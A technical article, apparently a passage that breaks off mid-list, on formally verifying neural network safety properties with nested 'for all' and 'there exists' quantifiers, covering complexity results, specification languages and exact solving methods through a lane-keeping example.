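# Verifying neural network safety properties with nested quantifiers

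## What is a property with nested quantifiers, and which safety questions need one?

Neural network verification means proving statements about the behaviour of trained networks. A test shows what a network does on one input, while a proof can cover all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. Nearly all the statements that verification tools handle today have the form "for every input in this region, the output is safe". Logicians call "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) quantifiers, and a statement of this form uses only the first.

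Many safety questions need both a "for all" and a "there exists" quantifier. For every position of a car on the road, is there a steering command that keeps the car on the road? Is there a sticker that makes a camera misread every road sign? In each question, one quantifier is inside the scope of the other, and the answer can depend on their order. Statements like these are called alternating properties. Current verifiers do not accept them as input because of how the verifiers work.

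### Verifying a property with one quantifier

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to the result. A ReLU network uses the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer may also skip this function, as the last one usually does. The whole network therefore computes a continuous, piecewise linear function. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example that computes the larger of two numbers: max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), where the last two terms together equal x₂.

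The standard verification problem, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state it, is to decide whether

∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P describes a region of inputs and Q describes the acceptable outputs. This is a universal property. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns networks that read five measurements of an approaching aircraft and choose one of five pieces of advice for the pilot. One of its properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Local robustness has the same form: every image within a small distance ε of a given image gets the same label.

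A verifier looks for a counterexample, an x with P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but showing that none exists is hard.

Take a vehicle that drifts from the middle of its lane. Let x be its offset and u a steering correction, both scaled to lie in [−1, 1], and suppose that a learned model predicts the next offset as

N(x, u) = x + ½·ReLU(x) + u.

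Only drift to the right (positive x) reinforces itself. N is a ReLU network because any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which lets the linear terms pass through the layers. The goal is |N(x, u)| ≤ 0.5.

Suppose the engineers have already chosen the rule u = −x and want to prove that it always meets the goal. Only x varies now, so the property is universal. Bound propagation starts from the known range of the input and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the output. The crudest version tracks only the end points of each range. Here x lies in [−1, 1], ½·ReLU(x) in [0, 0.5] and −x in [−1, 1], so the sum lies in [−2, 2.5]. This range is correct but too wide to be useful. The true range is [0, 0.5] because x and −x cancel, but the method treats them as independent.

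Better methods track linear expressions instead of end points. If the input z of a ReLU ranges over [a, b], with a < 0 < b, then ReLU(z) lies below the straight line from (a, 0) to (b, b), and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the lane example, the terms x and −x now cancel, leaving ½·ReLU(x). The upper line gives ½·ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/4 ≤ 0.5, and the lower line with α = 0 gives ½·ReLU(x) ≥ 0. These bounds prove the property.

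Bounds can still be too loose. Ask whether the rule u = −x ever leaves a negative offset, and use the lower line with α = 1. The bound is then ½x, which goes down to −0.5, so the verifier cannot tell. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. Where x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is simply x and the output is ½x, which is never negative. Where x < 0, ReLU(x) is zero and so is the output. Both halves are proved, so the whole is. (With α = 0 no split was necessary, but in a deep network no single choice of lines is tight everywhere.)

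*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general verification loop. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the network satisfies the property. If the bound is positive, the property is proved for that case. If it is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one case where the ReLU's input is nonnegative and another where it is negative, and computes a bound for each. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear and the verifier can find an exact answer. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. It may need a very long time, because K undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴷ cases.

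Verifiers do much better than that in practice. The verifier α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation on graphics processors and combines it with branch and bound. It placed first in the 2026 contest between verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest's benchmarks range from networks with about a hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

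### What changes when the quantifiers alternate

Now suppose that the engineers have no steering rule yet and want to know whether one is possible at all. They ask:

∀x ∈ [−1, 1] ∃u ∈ [−1, 1]: |N(x, u)| ≤ 0.5.

This is true. Choosing u = −x leaves ½·ReLU(x), which never exceeds 0.5. Swap the two quantifiers and the statement becomes

∃u ∈ [−1, 1] ∀x ∈ [−1, 1]: |N(x, u)| ≤ 0.5,

which is false. With u held fixed, the output climbs from u − 1 to u + 1.5 as x goes from −1 to 1. That is a spread of 2.5, and the goal interval is only 1 wide. The network, the ranges and the goal are all the same as before. Only the order changed.

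A standard way to keep track of quantifier order is to read the formula as a game. An opponent picks the values after ∀, trying to make the statement false, and a defender picks the values after ∃, trying to make it true. They move from left to right, and each sees all earlier moves. In ∀x ∃u, the defender sees the offset before steering, whereas in ∃u ∀x, the defender must choose the steering before the opponent picks the offset. A steering choice that works for every offset also works when the defender sees the offset first, so ∃u ∀x implies ∀x ∃u. The lane example shows that the converse fails.

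A defender who always wins ∀x ∃u has a strategy, which is a function that maps each x to a u that works. Logicians call it a Skolem function, or more plainly a witness function. In the lane example, u(x) = −x is a witness function, and a neural network trained to steer would be another candidate. At x = 1 the model gives 1.5 + u, and u = −1 is the only correction in the allowed range that meets the goal, so every witness function must have u(1) = −1. For ∃u ∀x, the defender chooses u before seeing x, so the witness is a single value.

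Tighten the goal to |N(x, u)| ≤ 0.4 and ∀x ∃u fails too. At x = 1 the best available correction, u = −1, leaves an offset of 0.5. (Every x above 14/15 fails in the same way.) In general, negation swaps the quantifiers and negates what follows them:

not (∀x ∃u: φ) is the same as ∃x ∀u: not φ.

So x = 1 is a refuting point. Running the network once confirms an ordinary counterexample to a universal property, but confirming that x = 1 refutes the steering property requires showing that every u fails there, which is itself a universal verification problem. When the defender moves first, the opponent needs a strategy that answers every u with an x that makes it fail. Against ∃u ∀x with the original goal, one such strategy is to answer x = 1 whenever u ≥ −0.25 and x = −1 otherwise. The output then always has absolute value at least 1.25.

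An ordinary verifier can answer the steering question in two extreme cases, which it can check directly. If all pairs (x, u) meet the goal, then every x has a good u, and if no pair meets it, then no x has one. Neither case holds in the lane example, where x = u = 1 gives 2.5 and x = u = 0 gives 0, and neither holds for most interesting questions. Formulas can also have more quantifiers. Two steps of driving with a gust of wind w in between give ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃u′, where the second correction u′ may depend on the gust but the first correction u may not.

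### Which safety questions have this form

Five kinds of question account for most of the interest in alternating properties of networks.

| Question | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | ∀x ∈ S ∃u ∈ U: N(x, u) ∈ G | Every state in S has an allowed action that leads into the goal set G. |
| Universal trigger | ∃t ∈ T ∀x ∈ X: f(x + t) = c | One pattern t, added to any input, makes the classifier answer c. |
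| Sufficient features | ∃A of size at most k, ∀z that agree with x on A: f(z) = f(x) | Some k features of the input x settle the answer, whatever the other features are. |
| Surjectivity | ∀y ∈ Y ∃x ∈ X: f(x) = y | Every output in Y comes from some input. |
| Matching second run | ∀x ∃z: f(z) = f(x) and s(z) ≠ s(x) | Every run has a twin with the same visible output and a different secret s. |

Some of these properties are desirable and others are not. An operator wants the safe-action property to hold, and also the matching-run property, because an observer who sees only the output then cannot work out the secret. A universal trigger is an attack, so the developer wants that property to be false, which means ∀t ∃x: f(x + t) ≠ c. This guarantee is weak because it only requires each trigger to fail on at least one input, so it would allow a sticker that fools the camera on all signs but one.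 A useful specification must be stronger, for instance by limiting the share of inputs that a trigger may fool. Surjectivity can be desirable or undesirable. In a generative model, it would mean that for every output in Y, including harmful ones, some input produces it.

Unlike the other questions, the feature question has A range over a finite collection of sets. In principle, one could therefore replace ∃A with a list of universal properties joined by "or" and give each to a verifier. For sets of ten pixels from a small 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the list would have about 2 × 10²² entries.

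A formula can contain both ∀ and ∃ without posing a real alternating question, because the player who moves second may have no real choice. Permutation invariance, for example, requires that reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. In Bollig's formula, for all x there exists a y such that the network gives y on every reordering of x. The defender can only choose the network's output on x itself, so one can delete ∃y and compare the outputs directly, which leaves a universal property. The same is true of hidden neurons. Bollig translates each ReLU into a logical formula that contains "there exists z", where z is the value before activation, but the input determines z.

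By that standard, surjectivity has nested quantifiers but injectivity does not, although textbooks usually present them as a pair. Injectivity means that different inputs always give different outputs: for all x and z, if f(x) = f(z) then x = z. It involves two runs of the network but only one quantifier, while surjectivity involves one run and two quantifiers. Bollig's maximum network is surjective, since the input (y, y) gives y for every y, but it is not injective, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1.

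Fairness properties are often universal too. They usually require that any two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision, which again quantifies over pairs. Properties that compare several runs are called hyperproperties, and only some of them alternate quantifiers. The matching-run property does, because for every run there must exist a matching one.

### What specification languages accept

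Verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a standard format that contains no quantifiers. A query declares networks and lists assertions about their inputs and outputs. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a query is satisfiable if some assignment to the inputs makes all the assertions true at once. Every query therefore has one implicit "exists" that covers all the inputs. To prove a universal property, a user writes its negation, which describes a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier answers "unsatisfiable". Cordeiro and colleagues complained that users of the format's first version had to do this negation by hand.

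*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version on 14 December 2025. A query can now refer to several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and values inside hidden layers. It can also declare that two networks are the same model, which lets a verifier reuse the bounds it computed for one copy on the other. Previously, people had to merge the copies into one large file. Users can therefore express injectivity, monotonicity and fairness across pairs as queries for two inputs that together violate the property.

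Surjectivity and steering still do not fit the format, because every input of every network copy falls under the same implicit "exists". The format therefore limits all 3,618 instances in this year's competition to a single kind of quantifier.

Vehicle is a language one level above VNN-LIB in which a user can write ∀ and ∃ directly. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes its compiler. An outermost ∃ becomes one or more queries, and an outermost ∀ becomes queries for a counterexample, with the answer reversed at the end. "And" and "or" then combine the finished answers in a tree. Nesting fails because the inner question in ∀x ∃u has a separate answer for each of infinitely many x, which a finite tree of yes-or-no results cannot represent. Daggitt and colleagues regard this restriction as unavoidable as long as solvers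 and VNN-LIB offer only satisfiability queries.

Vehicle's rule on mixing quantifiers has loosened. In version 0.14.1, Vehicle's *Quantifiers* page barred any property from using both "forall" and "exists" over infinite domains, and gave surjectivity as its example of what not to write. The current rule, in Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, bars only a quantifier inside the scope of one of the opposite type. "Every input gives at least 0.5, and some input gives at least 0.75" is now acceptable because it splits into two separate questions. Vehicle still rejects surjectivity, even when it is written with "forall" alone as "for all y, it is not the case that for all x, f(x) differs from y", because the negation turns the inner "forall" into an "exists".

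The restriction applies only to verification. For version 0.26.1, Vehicle's *Quantifiers* lists quantification over infinite sets as fully supported in training and in export to the proof tools Agda, Rocq, Imandra and Isabelle, but only partially supported in verification. So a user can write the property that every state has a safe action and export it to a proof assistant, but cannot have a network verifier decide it.

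Instead, people first choose the objects that the property says must exist. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a shallow ReLU network models the motion of a small flying drone. The underlying question, which has alternating quantifiers, is whether there is a controller and a measure of distance from rest such that the measure falls from every state in a region. The benchmark's designers trained both beforehand, so the verifier only has to check the "for every state" part.

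## How hard are such properties to decide?

For ReLU networks, a computer can in principle decide every alternating property in the table above. The problem is hard in the worst case even when the quantifiers never switch, and each switch adds difficulty that faster verifiers cannot offset. Some properties are easier to decide than is typical for their quantifier pattern, as surjectivity sometimes is.

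### From a network to a formula

Linear real arithmetic is a logic for statements about real numbers. Its formulas can add variables, multiply them by constants, compare the results, join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and quantify over variables, but they cannot multiply two variables. Bollig adds statements of the form N(x) = y, for a network N, and calls the result neural network logic. For ReLU networks, these statements add no expressive power, because they can be translated layer by layer into linear real arithmetic.

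Take one neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₘ, weights a₁, …, aₘ and constant b. Write z for its value before activation and y for its output. The neuron becomes the formula

z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ and ((z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)).

The weights are known constants, so no two variables multiply each other. Joining these formulas with "and" gives a layer, and joining the layers gives the network, with the output variables of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each neuron contributes one piece, so the formula grows only in proportion to the network. The steering question from the lane example becomes

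∀x ∈ [−1, 1] ∃u ∈ [−1, 1] ∃r ∃y: ((x ≤ 0 and r = 0) or (x > 0 and r = x)) and y = x + ½r + u and −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5.

The new variables r and y add no real switches between quantifiers, since the inputs determine their values. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that "some internal values fit the network and meet the goal" is equivalent to "all internal values that fit the network meet the goal", so the internal variables can take whichever quantifier their inputs have. This holds for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, including step functions.

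An algorithm can decide every sentence of linear real arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. Bollig proves this with automata, which are simple machines that read strings of symbols. A real number in binary is an infinite string of digits, and an automaton that reads several such strings side by side can check a sum by keeping track of the carry. The algorithm handles "there exists x" by erasing the string for x from the automaton, and "not" by building an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the original rejects. At the end, it checks whether the remaining automaton accepts any string. Alternating between erasing and negating can make the automaton grow exponentially.

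The translation needs a fixed number of network runs, so a hundred steps of driving can be written as a formula with a hundred copies of the network, but a question about all future time cannot be written this way. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide whether a system that repeatedly applies a continuous piecewise linear map of three variables is globally asymptotically stable, meaning roughly that every starting point settles at the origin. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) cites this result and Korda's observation that asymptotic stability remains undecidable for a linear system controlled by a small ReLU network.

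### What each switch of quantifiers costs

Complexity theorists classify problems by the evidence that settles them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce an unsafe output is in NP. The evidence is a list of which ReLUs are active, which makes the network linear, so linear programming can check it. Deciding whether a universal property holds is in coNP, because a counterexample is evidence for a "no".

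These problems are also complete for their classes, meaning they are as hard as anything in them. Bollig's proof encodes 3SAT as a network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "r₁ or r₂ or r₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. (A negated variable enters as 1 − r instead of r.) The network adds these expressions to count the satisfied clauses. For each input r, the network also outputs ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1, so requiring it to be zero forces the input to be a truth value. A fast method for deciding which outputs a ReLU network can reach would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

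The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to questions with more quantifiers. Its second level consists of Σ₂, for questions of the form "is there a short a such that every short b passes a quick check?", and Π₂, for questions of the form "for every short a, is there a short b that passes a quick check?" In 1985 Eduardo Sontag proved that, for any fixed k, deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for Σₖ if the first block is ∃, and for Πₖ if it is ∀.

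This works even though the hierarchy is about short strings and the variables range over a continuum, because linear conditions with short coefficients cut space into flat-sided pieces, and every nonempty piece contains a point whose coordinates are short fractions. In the lane example with the goal tightened to 0.4, the refuting points form one such piece, which contains x = 1.

Wurm combines Sontag's theorem with the translation, so that the class can be read off from the quantifiers.

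| Quantifiers | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x | NP | Some input gives an unsafe output. |
| ∀x | coNP | Every input in a region gets the same label. |
| ∀x ∃u | Π₂ | Every state has a safe action. |
| ∃t ∀x | Σ₂ | One trigger works on every input. |
| ∀x ∃u ∀w ∃u′ | Π₄ | Two steps of driving with a gust in between stay safe. |

These classes are upper bounds, so a particular property may be easier, but the general safe-action question is as hard as its class allows. We can show this by reducing a standard Π₂-complete problem to it: for all truth values of X₁, …, Xₙ, are there truth values of Y₁, …, Yₖ that satisfy a list of m clauses? The opponent's numbers xᵢ represent the X's and the defender's numbers uⱼ represent the Y's, where 0.6 or more means true and 0.4 or less means false. ReLUs can count the satisfied clauses much as before.

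Values near ½ cause the difficulty. Wurm points out for a similar network that a player who picks ½ can make a variable and its negation both false, which is impossible in logic. This doesn't help the defender, but it might help the opponent. To prevent that, the network outputs whichever is larger, the number of satisfied clauses minus m or the largest of the values 0.1 − |xᵢ − 0.5|. The defender wins if the output is at least zero, so an opponent who picks any xᵢ between 0.4 and 0.6 loses immediately. Otherwise the defender wins exactly when suitable truth values exist, so a fast method for the safe-action question would solve the original problem too.

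Some narrower problems are also second-level hard. Wurm proves that detecting a backdoor trigger whose values come from a finite list is Σ₂-complete. Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, studies whether a given collection of numbers can be arranged as the weights of a small ReLU network so that it meets a target. This problem is NP-complete when the target is to match two labelled examples, and Σ₂-complete, even without hidden neurons, when the target is to stay within 1 of another ReLU network on every point of the unit cube. For some other properties, only an upper bound is known. For example, Wurm shows that deciding whether every input in a region has a nearby input with a different label is in Π₂, but leaves its hardness open.

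### What a second-level result rules out

A complete verifier answers coNP questions. An algorithm for ∀x ∃u properties could call it repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next question. Wurm explains that if polynomially many calls (at most n³, say, for a network of size n), with only quick computations in between, were always enough for a problem that is complete for the second level, the whole hierarchy would collapse. Few complexity theorists believe that it does, since even a question with ten alternating blocks would then need only polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier.

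A faster verifier would not help, because the argument is about the number of calls and would hold even if each call took a single step. But the argument only rules out methods that always succeed and are always fast. A loop of verifier calls might still settle most questions in ten rounds if it is allowed to give up on the rest or take exponentially long on them.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, neither a "yes" nor a "no" answer to a Π₂-complete question always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the safe-action question, a state that refutes the property can be short to write down, but checking that it has no safe action is a coNP problem. A function that gives a safe action for every state would prove the property, but it may be too large to write down.

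### Why surjectivity can be easier

The quantifiers in surjectivity (∀y ∃x: f(x) = y) suggest that it belongs in Π₂, but with a single output it is in the first level. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose inputs range over all real vectors.

Their argument sets all the biases in f to zero, which gives a simpler function f₀. Multiplying an input of f₀ by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. So if f₀ is positive anywhere, scaling that input produces every positive value, and the same goes for negative values. Restoring the biases shifts the output by at most a fixed amount, so f still takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, and because f is continuous, it takes every value in between. So f is surjective exactly when f₀ is positive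 somewhere and negative somewhere, which means surjectivity can be decided with two existence questions instead of one question with alternating quantifiers.

Answering them can still be hard. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by encoding the question of whether the nodes of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network adds up w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j. Setting x to 1 in one group and 0 in the other makes this sum equal the total weight of the edges between the groups.

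Continuity also helps with a more practical version. Suppose a network has one output, its inputs range over a box, and we want to know whether it can produce every value in an interval [a, b]. It can if and only if some input gives a or less and some input gives b or more, so an ordinary verifier can decide this in two calls.

Limiting the number of inputs does not make the problem easy if the network can be deep. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that with one input and one output, surjectivity can be decided in polynomial time by computing f₀(1) and f₀(−1) and checking whether they have opposite signs. With two inputs, deciding surjectivity is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

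With several outputs the shortcut fails, because a continuous function into the plane can go around a point without reaching it. Froese, Grillo and Skutella wrote in 2024 that they believed the problem might be Π₂-complete for two or more outputs. Wurm's lemma places the problem in Π₂. Whether it is Π₂-hard still appears to be open, and the 2026 follow-up treats surjectivity only for one output.

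### When the weights are uncertain

So far the weights have been known constants. In real hardware they may not be, because radiation or an attacker can flip bits in memory and analog chips store each weight only approximately. If the coefficient ½ in the lane model could be any number w between 0.4 and 0.6, the model would contain the term w·ReLU(x). Linear real arithmetic cannot express this term because it is a product of two unknowns.

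Such questions need real arithmetic with multiplication. Alfred Tarski proved that this richer theory is also decidable, so alternating properties of networks with uncertain weights are decidable, though the known general methods take doubly exponential time. For properties with a single block of "there exists" quantifiers, the matching complexity class is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. It contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP and is probably larger.

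Wurm shows that verification with uncertain weights can be ∃ℝ-complete even for the simplest networks, whose nodes only pass on weighted sums. The problem is to decide whether some input and some choice of weights, each within its own interval, produce an output in a given set. When the weights are known, such a network is a single linear map plus a constant, and linear programming answers the usual verification questions in polynomial time.

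The proof fixes the input at 1. An edge with weight p then creates a node with value p, and a second edge from that node, with weight q, creates a node with value pq. Using the weight q again on an edge from the input gives another node the value q. Conditions on the output can then require that pq = 1, or that one value is the sum of two others. These two kinds of equation can encode any system of polynomial equations. The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even when the tolerance intervals shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. For ReLU networks, proving safety for all weights and all inputs is correspondingly hard.

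The construction uses the same weight on two edges, as convolutional layers do. Wurm leaves open the case where every edge has an independent weight and the case where only one weight is uncertain.

The difficulty comes from weights that can take any real value in a range. If the weights come from a finite list, an algorithm can guess them and then treat them as constants, which is why Myrisiotis's problem stays in Σ₂. Network repair, for example, asks whether changing at most k weights can make the network safe on every input. Wurm places this problem in Σ₂ if the new weights must lie on a finite grid, and in ∃∀ℝ if they can be any real numbers in a given range. ∃∀ℝ is the second level of a similar hierarchy for real arithmetic with multiplication.

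### When the activation functions are smooth

Many networks use curved activation functions instead of ReLU. Bollig considers networks that can mix ReLU with the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), the hyperbolic tangent and NLReLU(z) = ln(1 + max(0, z)). Translating these networks into formulas requires multiplication and the exponential function. For instance, y = σ(z) becomes y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide all sentences about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials.

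Verification for this mix of activation functions is exactly as hard to settle as Tarski's question, because the translation also works in reverse. For r between 0 and 1,

ln(r) = σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r),

so formulas about these networks can define the logarithm. (For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) is the logarithm already.) Reading the logarithm backwards gives the exponential, and adding logarithms gives multiplication. An algorithm that decided every alternating property of such networks would therefore answer Tarski's question. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Bollig's notes, from April 2026, still give the status of the problem as unknown.

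This obstacle applies to deciding all sentences with a single algorithm. Verifiers can still prove many individual properties by bounding the curved functions. A classifier whose only curved function is its final softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, also avoids the obstacle when only the winning label matters. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the verifier can drop it.

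### What this means for real networks

Worst-case hardness is weak evidence of how hard a typical network is to verify. Ordinary verification is coNP-complete, yet the benchmarks in the verifiers' contest include large image classifiers. Small random noise doesn't remove all the hard cases, according to a result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that Wurm reports. Even with such noise on every weight and constant, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The noise is applied to networks built to be hard, however, and trained networks may be nothing like them.

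The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025) show in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate a ReLU network's maximum to within a constant factor. Any bound computed in polynomial time must therefore be far from the true maximum on some networks, though it may be tight on the ones people use.

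Exact answers can be feasible to compute when the network has few inputs. Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2024) point out in *Query languages for neural networks* that a fixed query, even one with alternating quantifiers, can in principle be decided in time polynomial in the size of the network. They also call the algorithms "notoriously complex". The polynomial bound also requires fixed depth, because surjectivity is a fixed query but is NP-hard for deep networks with only two inputs.

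The polynomial can also be enormous. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons can have on the order of nʰᵈ linear regions. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues shows that listing them all is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption about how long 3SAT takes. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives about 10⁵¹ regions. Verifiers still prove properties of these networks, because one good bound can cover a huge number of regions at once.

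## How can an exact answer be computed?

Since linear real arithmetic can express every alternating property of a ReLU network, any exact method for that logic also works for networks. The oldest methods remove the quantifiers one at a time until only a comparison of numbers remains. Newer solvers search for winning moves in the game between opponent and defender, and learn from losing moves. These solvers are usually much faster, and some return a witness function along with the verdict.

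### Removing the quantifiers

Quantifier elimination rewrites a formula as an equivalent one without quantifiers. For linear inequalities, the classical technique is Fourier–Motzkin elimination. To remove "there exists u" from a list of inequalities joined by "and", it solves each inequality for u, which gives a lower or an upper bound on u. A suitable u exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. These comparisons do not contain u, so they can replace the original list.

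In the lane example, let g(x) = x + ½·ReLU(x) be the offset that the vehicle would reach without steering. Every x in [−1, 1] should have a u in [−1, 1] with |g(x) + u| ≤ 0.5. The lower bounds on u are −1 and −0.5 − g(x), and the upper bounds are 1 and 0.5 − g(x). That makes four comparisons:

- −1 ≤ 1, which is always true
- −1 ≤ 0.5 − g(x), which means g(x) ≤ 1.5
- −0.5 − g(x) ≤ 1, which means g(x) ≥ −1.5
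- −0.5 − g(x) ≤ 0.5 − g(x), which is always true

So a suitable u exists exactly when |g(x)| ≤ 1.5.

The ReLU splits this condition into two cases, because g(x) is x for negative offsets and 1.5x for positive ones. Together, the two cases give −1.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. To remove "for all x", we ask whether some x in [−1, 1] violates the condition, then eliminate that quantifier too. Such an x would have to be at most 1 and greater than 1, or at least −1 and less than −1.5. Both are impossible, so the property holds.

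With the tighter goal of 0.4, the condition becomes |g(x)| ≤ 1.4, or −1.4 ≤ x ≤ 14/15. Offsets above 14/15 violate this condition, so the property fails. Elimination finds all the offsets that refute the property, although one would be enough to show that it fails. Whenever the property holds, elimination also provides a witness function, because u(x) can be any value between the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. For the original goal, one witness function is u(x) = max(−1, −0.5 − g(x)).

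### Why elimination grows so fast

Eliminating a variable with p lower bounds and q upper bounds replaces those bounds with pq inequalities, one for each pair. If 20 inequalities split evenly between lower and upper bounds, eliminating one variable leaves 100 inequalities, eliminating a second can leave 2,500, and a third 1,562,500. In general, n inequalities can become 4·(n/4)^(2ᵏ) after k variables are eliminated, which is doubly exponential in k. Most of these inequalities are redundant, but checking whether one can be dropped requires solving a linear program.

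Fourier–Motzkin elimination only handles inequalities joined by "and", so a network with K undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ᴷ separate lists of inequalities. Within each list, the hidden neurons are easy to remove because each equals a known linear expression. The next switch of quantifiers is harder. After u is eliminated, x satisfies the condition if it satisfies every inequality in at least one list. An x that violates the condition must therefore violate at least one inequality in every list. With ten lists of four inequalities, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to choose one violated inequality from each list. Each further switch of quantifiers requires another expansion of this kind.

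Quantifier elimination also works for polynomials, and control engineers have used it to design controllers. In *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026) consider the method's high complexity one of the main limits on its practical use.

Automata can also compute this result. Bollig's construction erases the digit strings for u and for the network's internal values, leaving an automaton that accepts an offset exactly when the offset has a suitable correction. With the 0.4 goal, the largest offset it accepts is 14/15. In binary this is 0.111011101110…, so a loop of four states is enough to compare an offset with the limit digit by digit.

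Repeated negation could in principle make such automata grow without any reasonable bound, but linear real arithmetic needs only a restricted kind. Boigelot, Jodogne and Wolper showed that deterministic automata suffice in which any two states that can reach each other are both accepting or both rejecting. Negating such an automaton only requires swapping its accepting and rejecting states. Löding showed how to minimize it efficiently, and Klaedtke proved that the minimal automaton's size is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bollig takes these results as a sign that automata may run well in practice. One clear advantage over Fourier–Motzkin elimination is that the same construction can handle formulas that mix real numbers with integers.

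### Learning from counterexamples

Elimination describes every x that has a suitable u, and a verdict rarely requires that much information. The counterexample-guided loop tries to get by with less. For a property ∃u ∀x: φ(u, x), it keeps a finite list X of inputs, which starts empty, and repeats these steps:

1. Find a u that makes φ(u, x) true for every x in X. If there is none, stop: the property is false.
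2. Search for an x that makes φ(u, x) false. If there is none, stop: the property is true and u is a witness.
3. Add this x to X and return to step 1.

Each step involves only one kind of quantifier. When φ is about a network, step 2 is an ordinary verification query, and step 1 is an existence query about several copies of the network that share u.

The false version of the lane property requires a single correction to work for every offset. The loop might first try u = 0, which fails at x = 1, where the output is 1.5. The only correction that works for x = 1 is u = −1, but it fails at x = −1, where the output is −2. No u works for both offsets, so the loop stops, and the two counterexamples {1, −1} form a compact proof that the property is false.

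We decide the steering property, ∀x ∃u: φ, by running the loop on its negation, ∃x ∀u: not φ. Each candidate is an offset that might refute the property, and a counterexample to it is a correction that satisfies φ at that offset. If the loop runs out of candidates, the property is true.

Over the real numbers, the search may never finish. Suppose that the first candidate has g(x) = 1.4 and that the solver corrects it with u = −0.9, which only just meets the goal. This correction fails for any larger g(x), so the next candidate might have g(x) = 1.45, which the solver corrects with u = −0.95. The next pair might be 1.475 and −0.975, and the search can continue this way forever. The property is true, and the solver would have finished quickly if it had happened to pick u = −1.

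Slack in the property can prevent such endless runs. Suppose the solver always returns a correction that meets the goal with a margin of at least η, and moving x by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. Each correction then also works for every offset within η/L of the candidate. New candidates must therefore be at least this far from all earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many of them, though that number can still be extremely large when there are many state variables. The lane property has no slack at x = 1, where only one correction works.

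### Returning expressions instead of numbers

In linear arithmetic, we can repair the loop by returning an expression in x where the solver found a number. Farzan and Kincaid, in *Linear Arithmetic Satisfiability Via Strategy Improvement*, give a rule for choosing the expression, which they call model-guided term selection. It compares the number with the bounds on u at the current x:

- If the number equals one of the bounds, return that bound.
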